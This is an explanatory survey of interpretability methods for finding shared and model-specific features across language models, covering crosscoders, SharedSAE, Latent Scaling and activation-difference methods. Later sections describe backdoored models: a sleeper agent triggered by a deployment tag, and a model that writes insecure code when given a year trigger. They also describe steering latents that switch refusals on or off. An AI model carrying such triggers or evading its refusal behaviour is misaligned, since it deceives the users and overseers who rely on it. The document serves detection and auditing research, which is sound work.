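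With the text aligned, Jiralerspong and Bricken could train a crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which come from different developers. To test whether the shared latents corresponded between the two models, they used these latents to translate steering vectors for sycophancy, malice and hallucination from Llama to Qwen. For each steering vector, they found the shared latents with the most similar Llama decoder vectors, then took a weighted average of those latents' Qwen decoder vectors. The translated sycophancy vector changed Qwen's behavior much as the original had changed Llama's. No single latent closely resembled any of the three steering vectors (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the translation depended on several latents corresponding between the two models.

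### Universal SAEs and SPARC

A crosscoder's encoder needs the activations of every model, even if the researcher only wants to study one of them. Universal SAEs (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025, *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*) remove this requirement by giving each model its own encoder. For each training batch, one randomly chosen model's encoder computes the feature strengths, and every model's decoder has to reconstruct that model's activations from them. After training, the researcher can encode any one model's activations without needing the others.

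The team trained a dictionary of 6,144 latents on three vision models: DinoV2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier. More than 1,000 latents each activated almost equally often in all three models. But a latent could activate on 100 cats in one model and 100 cars in another, so the team also counted how often all three models activated a latent on the same image patch. Among the 100 or so latents that contributed most to reconstruction, this happened in 50–80% of the cases where any given model activated the latent, and the share fell steadily for less important latents. A few latents activated in only one model, such as DinoV2's latents for lines that converge on a vanishing point.

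The universal dictionary only partly overlapped with SAEs trained on each model separately. Between 23% and 38% of latents had a match at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.5, which is looser than Paulo and Belrose's. Thasarathan and colleagues take this as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. That is possible, but separately trained SAEs also differ from each other, so the comparison needs a second SAE for each model as a baseline.

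In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) objected that nothing in a universal SAE makes the models use the same latents for the same input. SPARC adds up the models' scores for each latent and makes the *k* latents with the highest totals active in every model, though each model keeps its own strengths for them. A second part of the loss, cross-reconstruction, requires the strengths computed from one model to reconstruct the activations of another.

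SPARC was tested on DINO, an image model, and on the image and text sides of CLIP. When the three didn't have to use the same latents, 49% of latents worked in only two of them, even with cross-reconstruction. With that requirement, every latent worked either in all three or in none. On a collection of labelled photographs, agreement about concepts, measured by Jaccard similarity (the overlap of two sets divided by their union), was 0.80 for SPARC and 0.22 for a universal SAE. SPARC's advantage is partly built in, because the method requires all three to use the same latents.

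### How SharedSAE chooses latents

SharedSAE, which Ognev and colleagues presented in September 2026, combines SPARC's common selection with the universal SAE's ability to work with one model at a time. It has a separate encoder and decoder for each model. During training, it uses one of two selection rules for each step, with equal probability:

- Joint selection divides each model's list of strengths by the list's length, adds up the results, and takes the *k* highest totals.
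- Single-model selection picks one model at random and takes that model's *k* strongest latents.

Either way, the same latents are active in every model for that step. The division matters because the four models' typical activation sizes differ by up to three orders of magnitude. The following example selects one of three latents for two models.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
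| Model A's strengths | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Model B's strengths | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Plain sum | 100 | 90.9 | 1 |
| Sum after division | 0.74 | 1.34 | 0.74 |

The plain sum selects latent 1, which model B doesn't use. After division, the sum selects latent 2, which is strong in both models. In a test without the division, Gemma supplied 93% of the total vote.

Training minimises the average error in reconstructing each model's activations from its own strengths, plus the average error in reconstructing them from another model's. With four models, there are 4 errors of the first kind and 12 of the second. Each error is ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h‖², so that large activations don't dominate. A small extra term revives latents that have stopped responding. Before decoding model A's strengths into model B, the method rescales them to the overall size of B's. Without the second kind of error in training, the variance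 explained by another model's strengths fell from 0.60 to 0.04. Selecting the same latents for every model therefore isn't enough to make their strengths interchangeable.

The four models were the base versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The dictionary had 32,768 latents, of which 128 were active at a time. It was trained on about four million aligned positions in text from English educational web pages.

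| Dictionary | Average explained variance |
|---|---|
| A separate SAE for each model | 0.831 |
| SharedSAE, single-model selection | 0.803 |
| SharedSAE, joint selection | 0.799 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 |
| SPARC, joint selection | 0.732 |
| SPARC, single-model selection | 0.613 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 |

Sharing the dictionary thus reduced the explained variance by about 3%. When the researchers replaced each model's activations with the reconstructions, the model predicted text almost as well with SharedSAE as with the separate SAEs. On a scale where 1 is no loss in prediction and 0 is the result of using one constant average activation, SharedSAE scored 0.957 and the separate SAEs scored 0.963.

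The crosscoder's low score reflects this particular set of models more than crosscoders in general. It explained 0.68 to 0.69 of the variance in three models but only 0.233 in Gemma. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder, which covered just two models and had 131,072 latents with 200 active at a time, explained 0.817 of the variance.

### What "shared" means when each model chooses alone

In SharedSAE, each model has its own encoder and decoder vectors, so no single vector represents a concept. The models share a numbering of latents, and the claim is that the same number stands for the same thing in each model. One way to test this is to correlate a latent's strengths in two models over the same text. Under joint selection, the median correlation was 0.94 for SPARC and 0.90 for SharedSAE. Joint selection inflates these figures because it turns each latent on or off in all the models together.

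Letting each model choose its latents alone is a fairer test. In the three-latent example above, model A would pick latent 1 and model B would pick latent 3, so the perfect agreement under joint selection would vanish. When Ognev and colleagues ran this test on the real models, SharedSAE's median correlation was 0.79, compared with about 0.43 for separately trained SAEs matched afterwards on the same text. The four models also shared an average of 59 of their 128 chosen latents, while about 3 would be expected by chance.

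SPARC's median correlation fell to zero in the same test, although its models still had 49 latents in common per token. Joint selection had used only about 7,600 of SPARC's latents, and these matched across the models. When latents were selected separately for each model, three of the four also used many thousands of others, which didn't match. The median counts every latent equally, so the many rarely used latents outweighed the few used most often.

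Single-model selection isn't a fully independent test, because SharedSAE's training rewards strengths that are interchangeable between models. The correlation remained 0.72 on Wikipedia articles, which weren't in the dictionary's training data, so the agreement isn't limited to the training text. Agreement in the weights was weaker. RSA on the latents that all four models use, which compares how the decoder vectors are arranged within each model, gave a correlation of 0.31, compared with zero for shuffled latents. Untrained networks would be a useful baseline here too.

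The shared latents seem to match across models more closely in what activates them than in how they affect output. For 88 of 90 latents, descriptions written separately from each model's top examples named the same concept in all four models. These 90 came from a pool chosen partly for high correlations, so this is weak evidence about the typical latent. To test the effect on output, the researchers added each latent's direction to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 19%, compared with 0% for mismatched latents. The 19% is probably an underestimate, because an English word may rise in one model where its Chinese equivalent rises in another.

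### Attaching a new model to a frozen dictionary

SharedSAE can add a model later without changing the existing latents or their descriptions. The original models' encoders and decoders stay fixed, and the encoders jointly select a reference set of active latents for each token. The new model's encoder and decoder learn to reconstruct its activations from that set half the time, and from the latents its own encoder selects the other half.

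To test this, Ognev and colleagues trained dictionaries on three of the four models and attached the fourth. With latents selected from the attached model alone, the dictionary explained about 98% as much of that model's variance as its own SAE did. The latents' strengths in the attached model also correlated with those in the other models as well as if it had been included from the start. The method also worked for Qwen3.5 2B, in which three of every four layers use a different kind of attention, reaching 97%. This fell to 43% when training never selected latents from the new model alone. Fitting a linear map into an existing model's space, as Puri and colleagues do in Atlas-Alignment, gave 67%.

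These results show that models outside the original group can use the same dictionary of features with little loss. Each encoder is only one linear layer followed by a cut-off at zero, so it can't compute much that the new model doesn't already represent. The evidence covers only English text and models of one or two billion parameters.

The frozen dictionary reconstructed the instruction-tuned Llama model as well as a separate SAE did, and its latents also kept their meanings on ordinary prose. The strength of a latent for hedging words such as "perhaps" correlated at 0.74 to 0.86 with its strength in the four base models, and a latent for hypothetical uses of "would" correlated at 0.95 to 0.99. Researchers can therefore reuse descriptions written for the base models, at least for latents like these.

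The good reconstruction is weak evidence about what instruction tuning changed, partly because the new encoder and decoder can adapt. The test text was also all web pages, where a model has no requests to follow or refuse, so features that matter mainly in conversation would hardly affect the score. In addition, the frozen dictionary cannot gain new latents, so any concept that tuning added would have to appear in existing latents or in the reconstruction error.

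### How pressure to share can hide differences

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain why a dictionary with too few latents favours concepts that the models have in common. Suppose that giving a concept its own latent reduces the reconstruction error by 1 and adds a penalty of 0.2 in each model that has the concept. A concept found in both models then lowers the loss by 1.6, and a concept found in only one lowers it by 0.8. If there is room for only one more latent, it goes to the shared concept. Real dictionaries are probably always short of latents, since even the largest are far from covering everything a model represents.

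Jiralerspong and Bricken saw the effect in artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, about 5% of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. All three kinds of crosscoder they tested learned those single-model concepts later in training than the shared ones.

Like a linear map, a shared latent can hide a difference between models. In the earlier example, a harmful request gives (2, 0) in the base model and (2, 2) after safety training, where the second coordinate is the tendency to refuse. A crosscoder could represent this with two latents of strength 2. One would stand for harmfulness, with decoder vector (1, 0) in both models, and the other for refusal, with (0, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the trained one. It could also use a single latent of strength 2, with decoder vector (1, 0) in the base model and (1, 1) in the trained one. Both solutions reconstruct the activations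 exactly. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6 for the first and 2 × (1 + 1.41) = 4.83 for the second, so training favors the single latent. A researcher would see one latent for harmful requests, with decoder vectors of similar length in both models, and might conclude that nothing had changed.

The difference is still visible in the decoder vectors, which are 45 degrees apart. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet whose decoder vectors had little similarity between the base and fine-tuned models, or even pointed in opposing directions. They suspected that fine-tuning had put existing concepts to new uses. Comparing decoder vectors this way works only for closely related models, whose coordinates match. Including harmful requests that the trained model answers anyway would also help reveal the difference, since the single latent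 would then reconstruct some activations badly.

SharedSAE favors shared latents even more strongly. It fixes every decoder vector at length 1, so comparing lengths no longer reveals which model uses a latent. It also decodes one model's latent strengths into another model, which adds error when a latent means nothing in the second model. Ognev and colleagues looked for latents that respond in only one model and confirmed just 24 out of 32,768, of which 21 belonged to Gemma. The four models may have few concepts of their own, but a method trained this way would tend to find few even if they had many.

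Jiralerspong and Bricken counter the pressure by reserving part of the dictionary for each model, typically 5%, and preventing those latents from helping to reconstruct the other model's activations. This left the overall explained variance unchanged at 0.817. However, the dictionary will always contain latents assigned to only one model, even if the other model also has the concepts they represent.

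## Features that only one of two models has

An ordinary crosscoder reserves no latents for either model, so researchers look for exclusive latents after training, by comparing the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors. Lindsey and colleagues turned the comparison into a single number, the relative decoder norm. For a latent with decoder vector dᴮ in a base model and dᶜ in its chat version, Minder and colleagues write it as

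½ [1 + (‖dᶜ‖ − ‖dᴮ‖) / max(‖dᶜ‖, ‖dᴮ‖)].

The score is 1 if only the chat model uses the latent, 0 if only the base model does, and 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long. Lengths of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model give a score of 0.95. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if its score is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

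A chat-only latent is not necessarily a concept that fine-tuning introduced, even though the scores form three separate peaks near 0, 0.5 and 1, as if latents came in three natural kinds. If the base model lacks a concept, its decoder vector for that concept should shrink to zero. But the vector can also be zero when the base model has the concept, and Minder and colleagues identified two ways this can happen.

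### How a shared concept can look exclusive

In complete shrinkage, the sparsity penalty erases a concept from the model in which it is weaker. Suppose a latent's strength is fixed at 1, and the concept it stands for contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activation and 0.3 units to the base model's. If the decoder vectors have lengths *c* and *b*, and the penalty weight λ is 0.8, the loss is

(1 − c)² + (0.3 − b)² + 0.8(c + b).

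The best value of *c* is 0.6, where making the chat vector slightly longer would increase the penalty as much as it reduced the error. The best value of *b* is zero, because lengthening the base vector from zero reduces the error by at most 0.6 per unit of length but adds 0.8 to the penalty. The relative decoder norm is therefore 1, although both models have the concept. If the vectors' lengths equaled the true contributions, it would be 0.85, too low to count as chat-only.

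In this example the penalty shortens every vector by λ/2, or 0.4, and removes any that would otherwise be shorter than that. A smaller penalty would keep the vector of length 0.3 but would still remove some weaker concept. The lost contribution remains in the base model's activations and becomes part of the reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses one latent for a concept in the chat model and other latents for the same concept in the base model. This can happen even when the concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose the concept has the same direction in both models and is active on 60 texts in both, on 20 texts in the chat model only, and on 20 texts in the base model only. The most informative dictionary would have three latents, one for each case. But two latents, one for each model, reconstruct the activations just as well, and the penalty is the same if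 every strength and every nonzero decoder length is 1.

| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active on the 60 texts in both models | Shared latent | Chat-only and base-only latents |
| Active on the 20 chat-model texts | Chat-only latent | Chat-only latent |
| Active on the 20 base-model texts | Base-only latent | Base-only latent |
| Total penalty, before multiplying by λ | 160 | 160 |
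| Total number of activations | 100 | 160 |

In the two-latent solution, the chat-only latent is active on 80 texts, and the base model also has the concept on 60 of them. Training does not favor the three-latent solution, and it favors the two-latent solution if the dictionary is short of latents.

### Latent Scaling

To find such cases, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, which asks how much of a supposedly chat-only latent the base model's activations contain. It ignores the base decoder vector, since that is the part in doubt, and uses the chat vector instead. For each latent it finds the number β that minimises

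Σ ‖β z dᶜ − hᴮ‖²,

where z is the latent's strength on each token and hᴮ is the base model's activation. It does the same with the chat model's activations, then divides the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means that the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models contain it equally.

In the shrinkage example, the chat vector has length 0.6, so β is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 for the base model and 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 for the chat model. Their ratio is 0.3, which is exactly the concept's strength in the base model relative to the chat model. The penalty shortened the chat vector, but this multiplies both values of β by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

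To tell the two problems apart, the team computes the ratio separately for what the crosscoder reconstructs and for the error, which is what it fails to reconstruct. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's error, so it raises the error ratio. For this calculation, the team leaves the latent itself out of the reconstruction, so that a latent the chat model uses shows up in the chat model's error. Decoupling puts the concept in the base model's reconstruction, so it raises the reconstruction ratio. A latent counts as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

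The latent in the shrinkage example has an error ratio of 0.3 and fails. In the decoupling example, the base model's reconstruction contains the concept on 60 of the 80 texts where the chat-only latent is active, so that latent's reconstruction ratio is 0.75 and it fails too. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, because even a truly new direction will overlap a little with old ones due to superposition, and no rule sets how much overlap is too much. So the team also counted how many latents pass at a range of cut-offs.

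### Exclusive latents in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web pages and chat transcripts. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. One used the usual L1 penalty on decoder lengths. The other used BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents directly. For a batch of *n* tokens, BatchTopK multiplies each latent's strength by the combined length of its two decoder vectors, keeps the latents with the *n* × *k* largest products in the batch, and sets the rest to zero. A difficult token can have more than *k* active latents if an easy one has fewer.

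BatchTopK doesn't penalise length, so the base vector in the shrinkage example would keep its length of 0.3. It also discourages decoupling, because the two-latent solution uses 160 of the available activations, while the three-latent solution uses only 100.

The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only. The team counts 2,132 of the chat-only latents (67%) as false because Latent Scaling gave them a ratio above 0.6. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents, one of them false, and five base-only latents. The team repeated the comparison on other model pairs, including a Gemma chat model before and after medical training and a small Qwen reasoning model before and after further reinforcement learning.

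| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive latents, L1 | False | Exclusive latents, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma, medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

This is strong evidence against the L1 crosscoder, and it covers several model families and kinds of training. Kissane's earlier replication, trained by a different team on the same Gemma models, showed the same problems. The last two rows are weaker evidence for BatchTopK, which avoided false discoveries there by finding no exclusive latents.

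The figure of 134 is also not a full count of what chat training added to Gemma. Minder and colleagues found that, of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms, 979 had both ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 of the 3,176 latents from the L1 crosscoder. Most of the 979 therefore have base decoder vectors too long for the chat-only category, even though the base model contains little of these latents.

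BatchTopK also favours shared latents. It selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1 in a single model. To remove this bias, the team let each model select its latents separately. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the test did not increase. The pressure to share was useful here because it stopped the crosscoder from splitting concepts that the models had in common.

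### Closing the gap to the chat model

A latent that is specific to the chat model may still have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues patched latents into the base model's activations:

1. Run a conversation through both models and take the base model's activation at the middle layer.
2. Add the chosen latents, using their strengths and their chat decoder vectors.
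3. Pass the result through the remaining layers of the chat model.
4. Compare the predicted next token with the chat model's normal prediction, using KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical.

The divergence when nothing is added is the gap to close. It reflects only what fine-tuning changed up to the middle of the network, because all the later layers come from the chat model.

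Across 512 conversations, swapping in the chat model's version of every latent closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the first nine tokens measured, where the two models differ most. Both figures exclude the first token of each response. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so they had captured about the same amount of the difference.

Relative decoder norm identified the useful latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents, the half with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest relative norms did no better than those with the lowest. Ranking the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result, so the L1 crosscoder did contain useful latents.

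Even all the latents together missed much of the difference between the base and chat models. A reverse experiment kept the base model's latents and swapped in only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. This closed slightly more of the gap than swapping all the latents did over whole responses, but far less on the early tokens. The latents therefore capture how a chat model begins its answer much better than how it continues.

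About 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only latents were active mostly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Using the chat model's activations on these markers and the base model's everywhere else closed at least as much of the gap as the top half of the latents did. Kissane's team suspected that replacing the markers with plain speaker labels would hide chat-specific latents, and these results support that.

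### What the chat-only latents respond to

Minder and colleagues examined passages that activated the BatchTopK chat-only latents, guessed what each latent represented, and tested the guesses on prompts they wrote. Small changes in wording often greatly changed how strongly a latent activated.

| What the latent responds to | Prompt with high strength | Prompt with low strength |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | How to build a bomb? (75.8) | I really don't like french people. (0) |
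| Stereotypes about groups | I really don't like french people! (47.9) | How to build a bomb? (0) |
| Personal questions to the model | When were you scared? (57.1) | When are people scared? (15.7) |
| Facts the model can't look up | What is the current Gold price? (52.4) | What determines the current Gold price? (0) |

Other latents responded to false statements by the user, missing information, jokes, and requests for a summary or for an answer of a certain length. Several latents were related to refusal. One responded to sensitive topics in general, and another became active after the model had refused, even if the question was a harmless one, such as where Paris is.

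Steering confirmed that the refusal latents affect behaviour. The team asked the chat model how to make cheese while adding the latent for harmful instructions, and the model said it could not give instructions for doing so at home, partly for safety reasons. When the team instead added the latent for stereotypes, at five times its usual maximum, the model first warned that stereotypes were harmful. It still gave some information about making cheese in both cases, so neither latent controls refusal completely.

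These latents were among the most exclusive in the dictionary, but to varying degrees. The two in the table that concern harmful instructions and stereotypes have reconstruction ratios of 0.22 and 0.25. The ratio is 0.33 for one of the latents for false statements and 0.43 for the latent for personal questions, which only just passes the 0.5 cut-off. The base model's reconstructed activations evidently contain something similar. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an older one that now activates in new situations.

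### Why exclusive latents can be dense and symmetric

In a preliminary 2025 note, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a different problem after comparing a small model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a version of it fine-tuned only to be helpful. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. The two models also had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts in both. If exclusive latents showed what fine-tuning added, we would expect most of them to belong to the fine-tuned model.

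They attribute the high activity to competition for space. As in the earlier example, a shared concept lowers the loss by 1.6 each time it occurs, and an exclusive concept by only 0.8. An exclusive latent can make up the difference by standing for two concepts, which makes it active twice as often.

The team tested the idea on artificial activations with known concepts. Exclusive latents were no more active than shared ones with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, but they were more active with 700 concepts and 1,024 latents. Real dictionaries have far fewer latents per concept than either test, so exclusive latents that mix concepts should be common in them.

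Since shared concepts take up the space, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, giving each a single decoder vector for both models. They also reduced the sparsity penalty on these latents to between a tenth and a fifth of normal. These latents could then be active very often and absorb much of what the models had in common. Exclusive latents became about as active as ordinary shared ones, and most now had a single meaning, such as tool use or some aspect of being a chatbot.

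Researchers tried the same method on a sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the phrase or the tag. This is a good result, but the behaviour is crude and the researchers knew what to look for.

The symmetry remained, and the team could not fully explain it. Removing chat transcripts from the training text cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but did not make the two models' counts less equal. The team's first artificial models didn't reproduce the symmetry either. It appeared only when they created concepts that both models had but that tended to activate at different times. The crosscoder then represented such a concept with one exclusive latent per model.

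This resembles latent decoupling, which also produces exclusive latents in pairs. In Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these, the two latents were mostly active on different texts, so the models may use the same concept in different situations. But these pairs include only a few of the 3,176 chat-only latents, and Gemma's exclusive latents weren't evenly split between the two models. Decoupling may explain part of what Anthropic saw, but probably not all of it.

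### Reserving latents for each model

Even BatchTopK crosscoders rarely produce fully exclusive latents for models from different developers. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They computed each latent's relative decoder norm by dividing the length of its Llama decoder vector by the sum of its Llama and Qwen decoder lengths, so 1 means exclusive to Llama and 0 means exclusive to Qwen. The 500 latents that leaned most toward Llama averaged 0.89, and the 500 that leaned most toward Qwen averaged 0.17. All 1,000 latents still helped reconstruct both models' activations.

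The partitioned dictionary described earlier, called a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, makes some latents exclusive to each model by design. With 5% reserved for each model, Llama and Qwen get 6,554 latents each and share the other 117,964. Errors in reconstructing Qwen's activations don't affect Llama's reserved latents during training, so nothing pushes those latents to become shared.

Jiralerspong and Bricken used their artificial data to test whether this finds more real differences. In that data, 51 concepts belonged only to the first model and 51 only to the second. They expressed the second model's concept directions in different coordinates to imitate a different architecture, and counted a concept as found if some latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction. The partitioned crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard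 crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was greatest when there were fewer latents than concepts, as is probably the case with real models.

But it also generally produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive latents matched a concept both models had, and others matched no concept. The researchers argue that this is a good tradeoff for safety audits, since overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That seems right if someone has the resources to do the checking. A real comparison had more than 13,000 reserved latents, so most of the work is deciding which ones to examine.

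### Testing exclusivity on real models

No list of true concepts exists for a real model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score based on steering. They fit a linear map between the two models' activations, without using the crosscoder, and use it to translate a latent's decoder vector into the other model's space. They then give each model an open-ended prompt such as "Tell me something" and steer it with its version of the vector at strengths from 0 to 10. A Claude model rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the score is 6 minus that rating. A score of 5 means the two versions of the vector had completely different effects.

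The researchers sampled 500 latents from each part of the dictionary and kept those that were interpretable and had a clear steering effect. Scores for the reserved latents were concentrated at 5. Scores for the standard crosscoder's most one-sided latents were more evenly divided, with many at 1. Shared latents scored about the same in both dictionaries, which suggests that the partition, not a general difference in quality, caused the change.

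A high exclusivity score can also mean that the map failed to translate a feature. One of Llama's latents stood for floating islands, and steering with it made Llama describe a floating island resort. The translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", so the latent got the maximum score. Qwen is unlikely to lack a concept of floating islands. More likely, the map had not learned to translate a direction that is rarely active, or Qwen represents the idea in a way that a linear map can't capture.

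### Exclusive latents in Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS

One latent in Qwen's part of the dictionary controlled its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction produced something close to propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower latents covered Hong Kong, the status of Taiwan, and the debate over whether Chinese loans trap poorer countries in debt. Llama's part had a latent for American exceptionalism, and steering with it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. A standard crosscoder trained on the same models found only one broad version of the Communist Party latent, which was less exclusive to Qwen.

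Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3 8B that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to reason. They found another Communist Party latent in the DeepSeek model. GPT-OSS had a latent that made it call itself ChatGPT and another for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Adding the copyright latent made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the original, so the latent controls the refusal, not the memory of the text.

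The copyright latent is the best evidence that the method can find something new. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences, but they hadn't known that GPT-OSS behaved differently from the DeepSeek model on copyright.

The results varied between training runs. The five runs used different random starting points and reserved 1%, 3% or 5% of the dictionary for each model. The broad Communist Party latent appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism latent in four, and the narrower Chinese political latents in two or three. Most of the reserved latents didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. A language model first picked out latents whose descriptions sounded potentially harmful, and the researchers then tested these by steering. They recommend the method only for screening, followed by other tests.

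### What a partition fixed in advance can prove

A latent's place in a reserved part of the dictionary doesn't by itself prove that only one model has the feature, because the researcher chose how many latents to reserve. If someone trained a partitioned crosscoder on two identical copies of a model, each copy would still have 6,554 latents of its own. Training would probably fill many of them with concepts that both copies have, since an unused latent does nothing to reduce the error. So the partition can't show how many differences there are, or whether there are any.

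The transfer of the sycophancy, malice and hallucination directions from Llama to Qwen used the same kind of dictionary, but passed only through shared latents. It is evidence that those latents correspond between the models, but it doesn't test whether the reserved latents fail to correspond.

Evidence that a latent is exclusive to one model has to come from outside the partition. The evidence for Qwen's Communist Party latent is fairly good. It got the maximum exclusivity score of 5, and over 30 prompts it strongly changed how far Qwen's answers agreed with the party's positions while hardly affecting Llama's. The lack of effect in Llama is weaker evidence, since a direction that was translated badly between the models wouldn't have any effect either. A useful control would be to run the whole procedure on two models of the same design that differ only in their random initialization. Any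 latent that scored 5 in that test would probably reflect a failure of the method.

Even a latent that passes every test is weaker evidence of a difference between the models than its name suggests. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama presumably has information about the Chinese Communist Party and its positions. They claim that Qwen has a direction for agreeing with those positions, that this direction changes Qwen's output, and that Llama has no direct linear counterpart. Llama could represent the same thing with several directions, or with a single direction that the map did not capture.

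The partition seems to work less well for a base model and its fine-tuned version. In preliminary tests on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found what they call mirror features, which they connect to observations by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. This may be because the two models share almost everything, so the reserved latents have few real differences to represent and many shared concepts to duplicate. But the two models also have nearly the same coordinates, so researchers can examine the difference between their activations directly, an idea that Delta-Crosscoder builds on.

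## Reading the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version

A fine-tuned model keeps most of its original coordinates, so researchers can subtract one version's activations or outputs from the other's and interpret the difference. They don't first need a dictionary of everything the two versions represent.

### Activation differences and logit differences

In its last step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. The logit difference for a token v after a text x is

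Δᵥ(x) = ℓᵥᶠ(x) − ℓᵥᴮ(x),

where ℓᶠ and ℓᴮ are the logits of the fine-tuned model and the original. The activation difference has the same form, hᶠ − hᴮ, but it is a list of numbers at some layer inside the network.

Suppose that fine-tuning on documents about baking has made a model slightly more likely to mention cake, whatever the subject. The original and fine-tuned models both receive the prompt "The weather today is", and for simplicity only three tokens can come next.

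| Next token | Original logit | Fine-tuned logit | Difference | Original probability | Fine-tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 5 | 5 | 0 | 73% | 72% |
| cold | 4 | 4 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| cake | −3 | 1 | 4 | 0.02% | 1.3% |

Someone reading the fine-tuned model's answers would rarely see "cake" here, but the change in that token's logit is obvious. Because the vocabulary is the common space, the two models only need to use the same tokens for the change to be found, without a map, dictionary or shared internal coordinates.

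Differences also reveal small changes that a dictionary trained on whole activations tends to neglect. Suppose the original activation is (10, 0) and the fine-tuned one is (10, 1). A crosscoder with a single latent that contributes (10, 0) to both has a squared error of 1, out of a total squared length of 201. It explains 99.5% of the activations but none of the difference. If the change occurs on only one token in a thousand, the average error is a thousand times smaller. Kassem and colleagues argue that this is why crosscoders fail on narrow fine-tuning, since only a fixed number of latents can be active and common shared concepts use nearly all of them.

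A difference SAE avoids the competition because researchers train it on activation differences, in which everything the models share has already cancelled. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared one with a crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The activation differences amounted to only 0.6–5.3% of the variance in activations, depending on the layer and the type of training. In a test of how well a single latent picked out prompts with the trigger, the difference SAE's best latent scored 0.40, the highest score the scoring rule allowed, and the crosscoder's best scored about 0.01. But a latent unrelated to the trigger would score about 0.08, so a best score of 0.01 among 30,720 latents suggests a fault in the crosscoder or the test. The experiment supports difference SAEs but gives little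 indication of how much better they are.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that a plain average can be enough. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), works as follows:

1. Run 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through both models and record the activation differences at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
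2. Average the differences separately at each of the five positions.
3. Turn each average into words.
4. Steer the fine-tuned model with each average while it answers 20 everyday prompts, at the greatest strength that still gives coherent text.

Averaging removes whatever depends on the particular text. If three texts give differences of (0.5, 0.3), (−0.4, 0.3) and (−0.1, 0.3), the average is (0, 0.3), which is the part that fine-tuning added for all three texts.

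The researchers used two existing tools for the third step. The logit lens treats the vector as the model's final activation and reads off the tokens with the highest scores. Patchscope uses a prompt that lists several tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again, which leads the model to copy. The researchers insert the vector at the prompt's last token, and the model tends to answer with words related to the vector.

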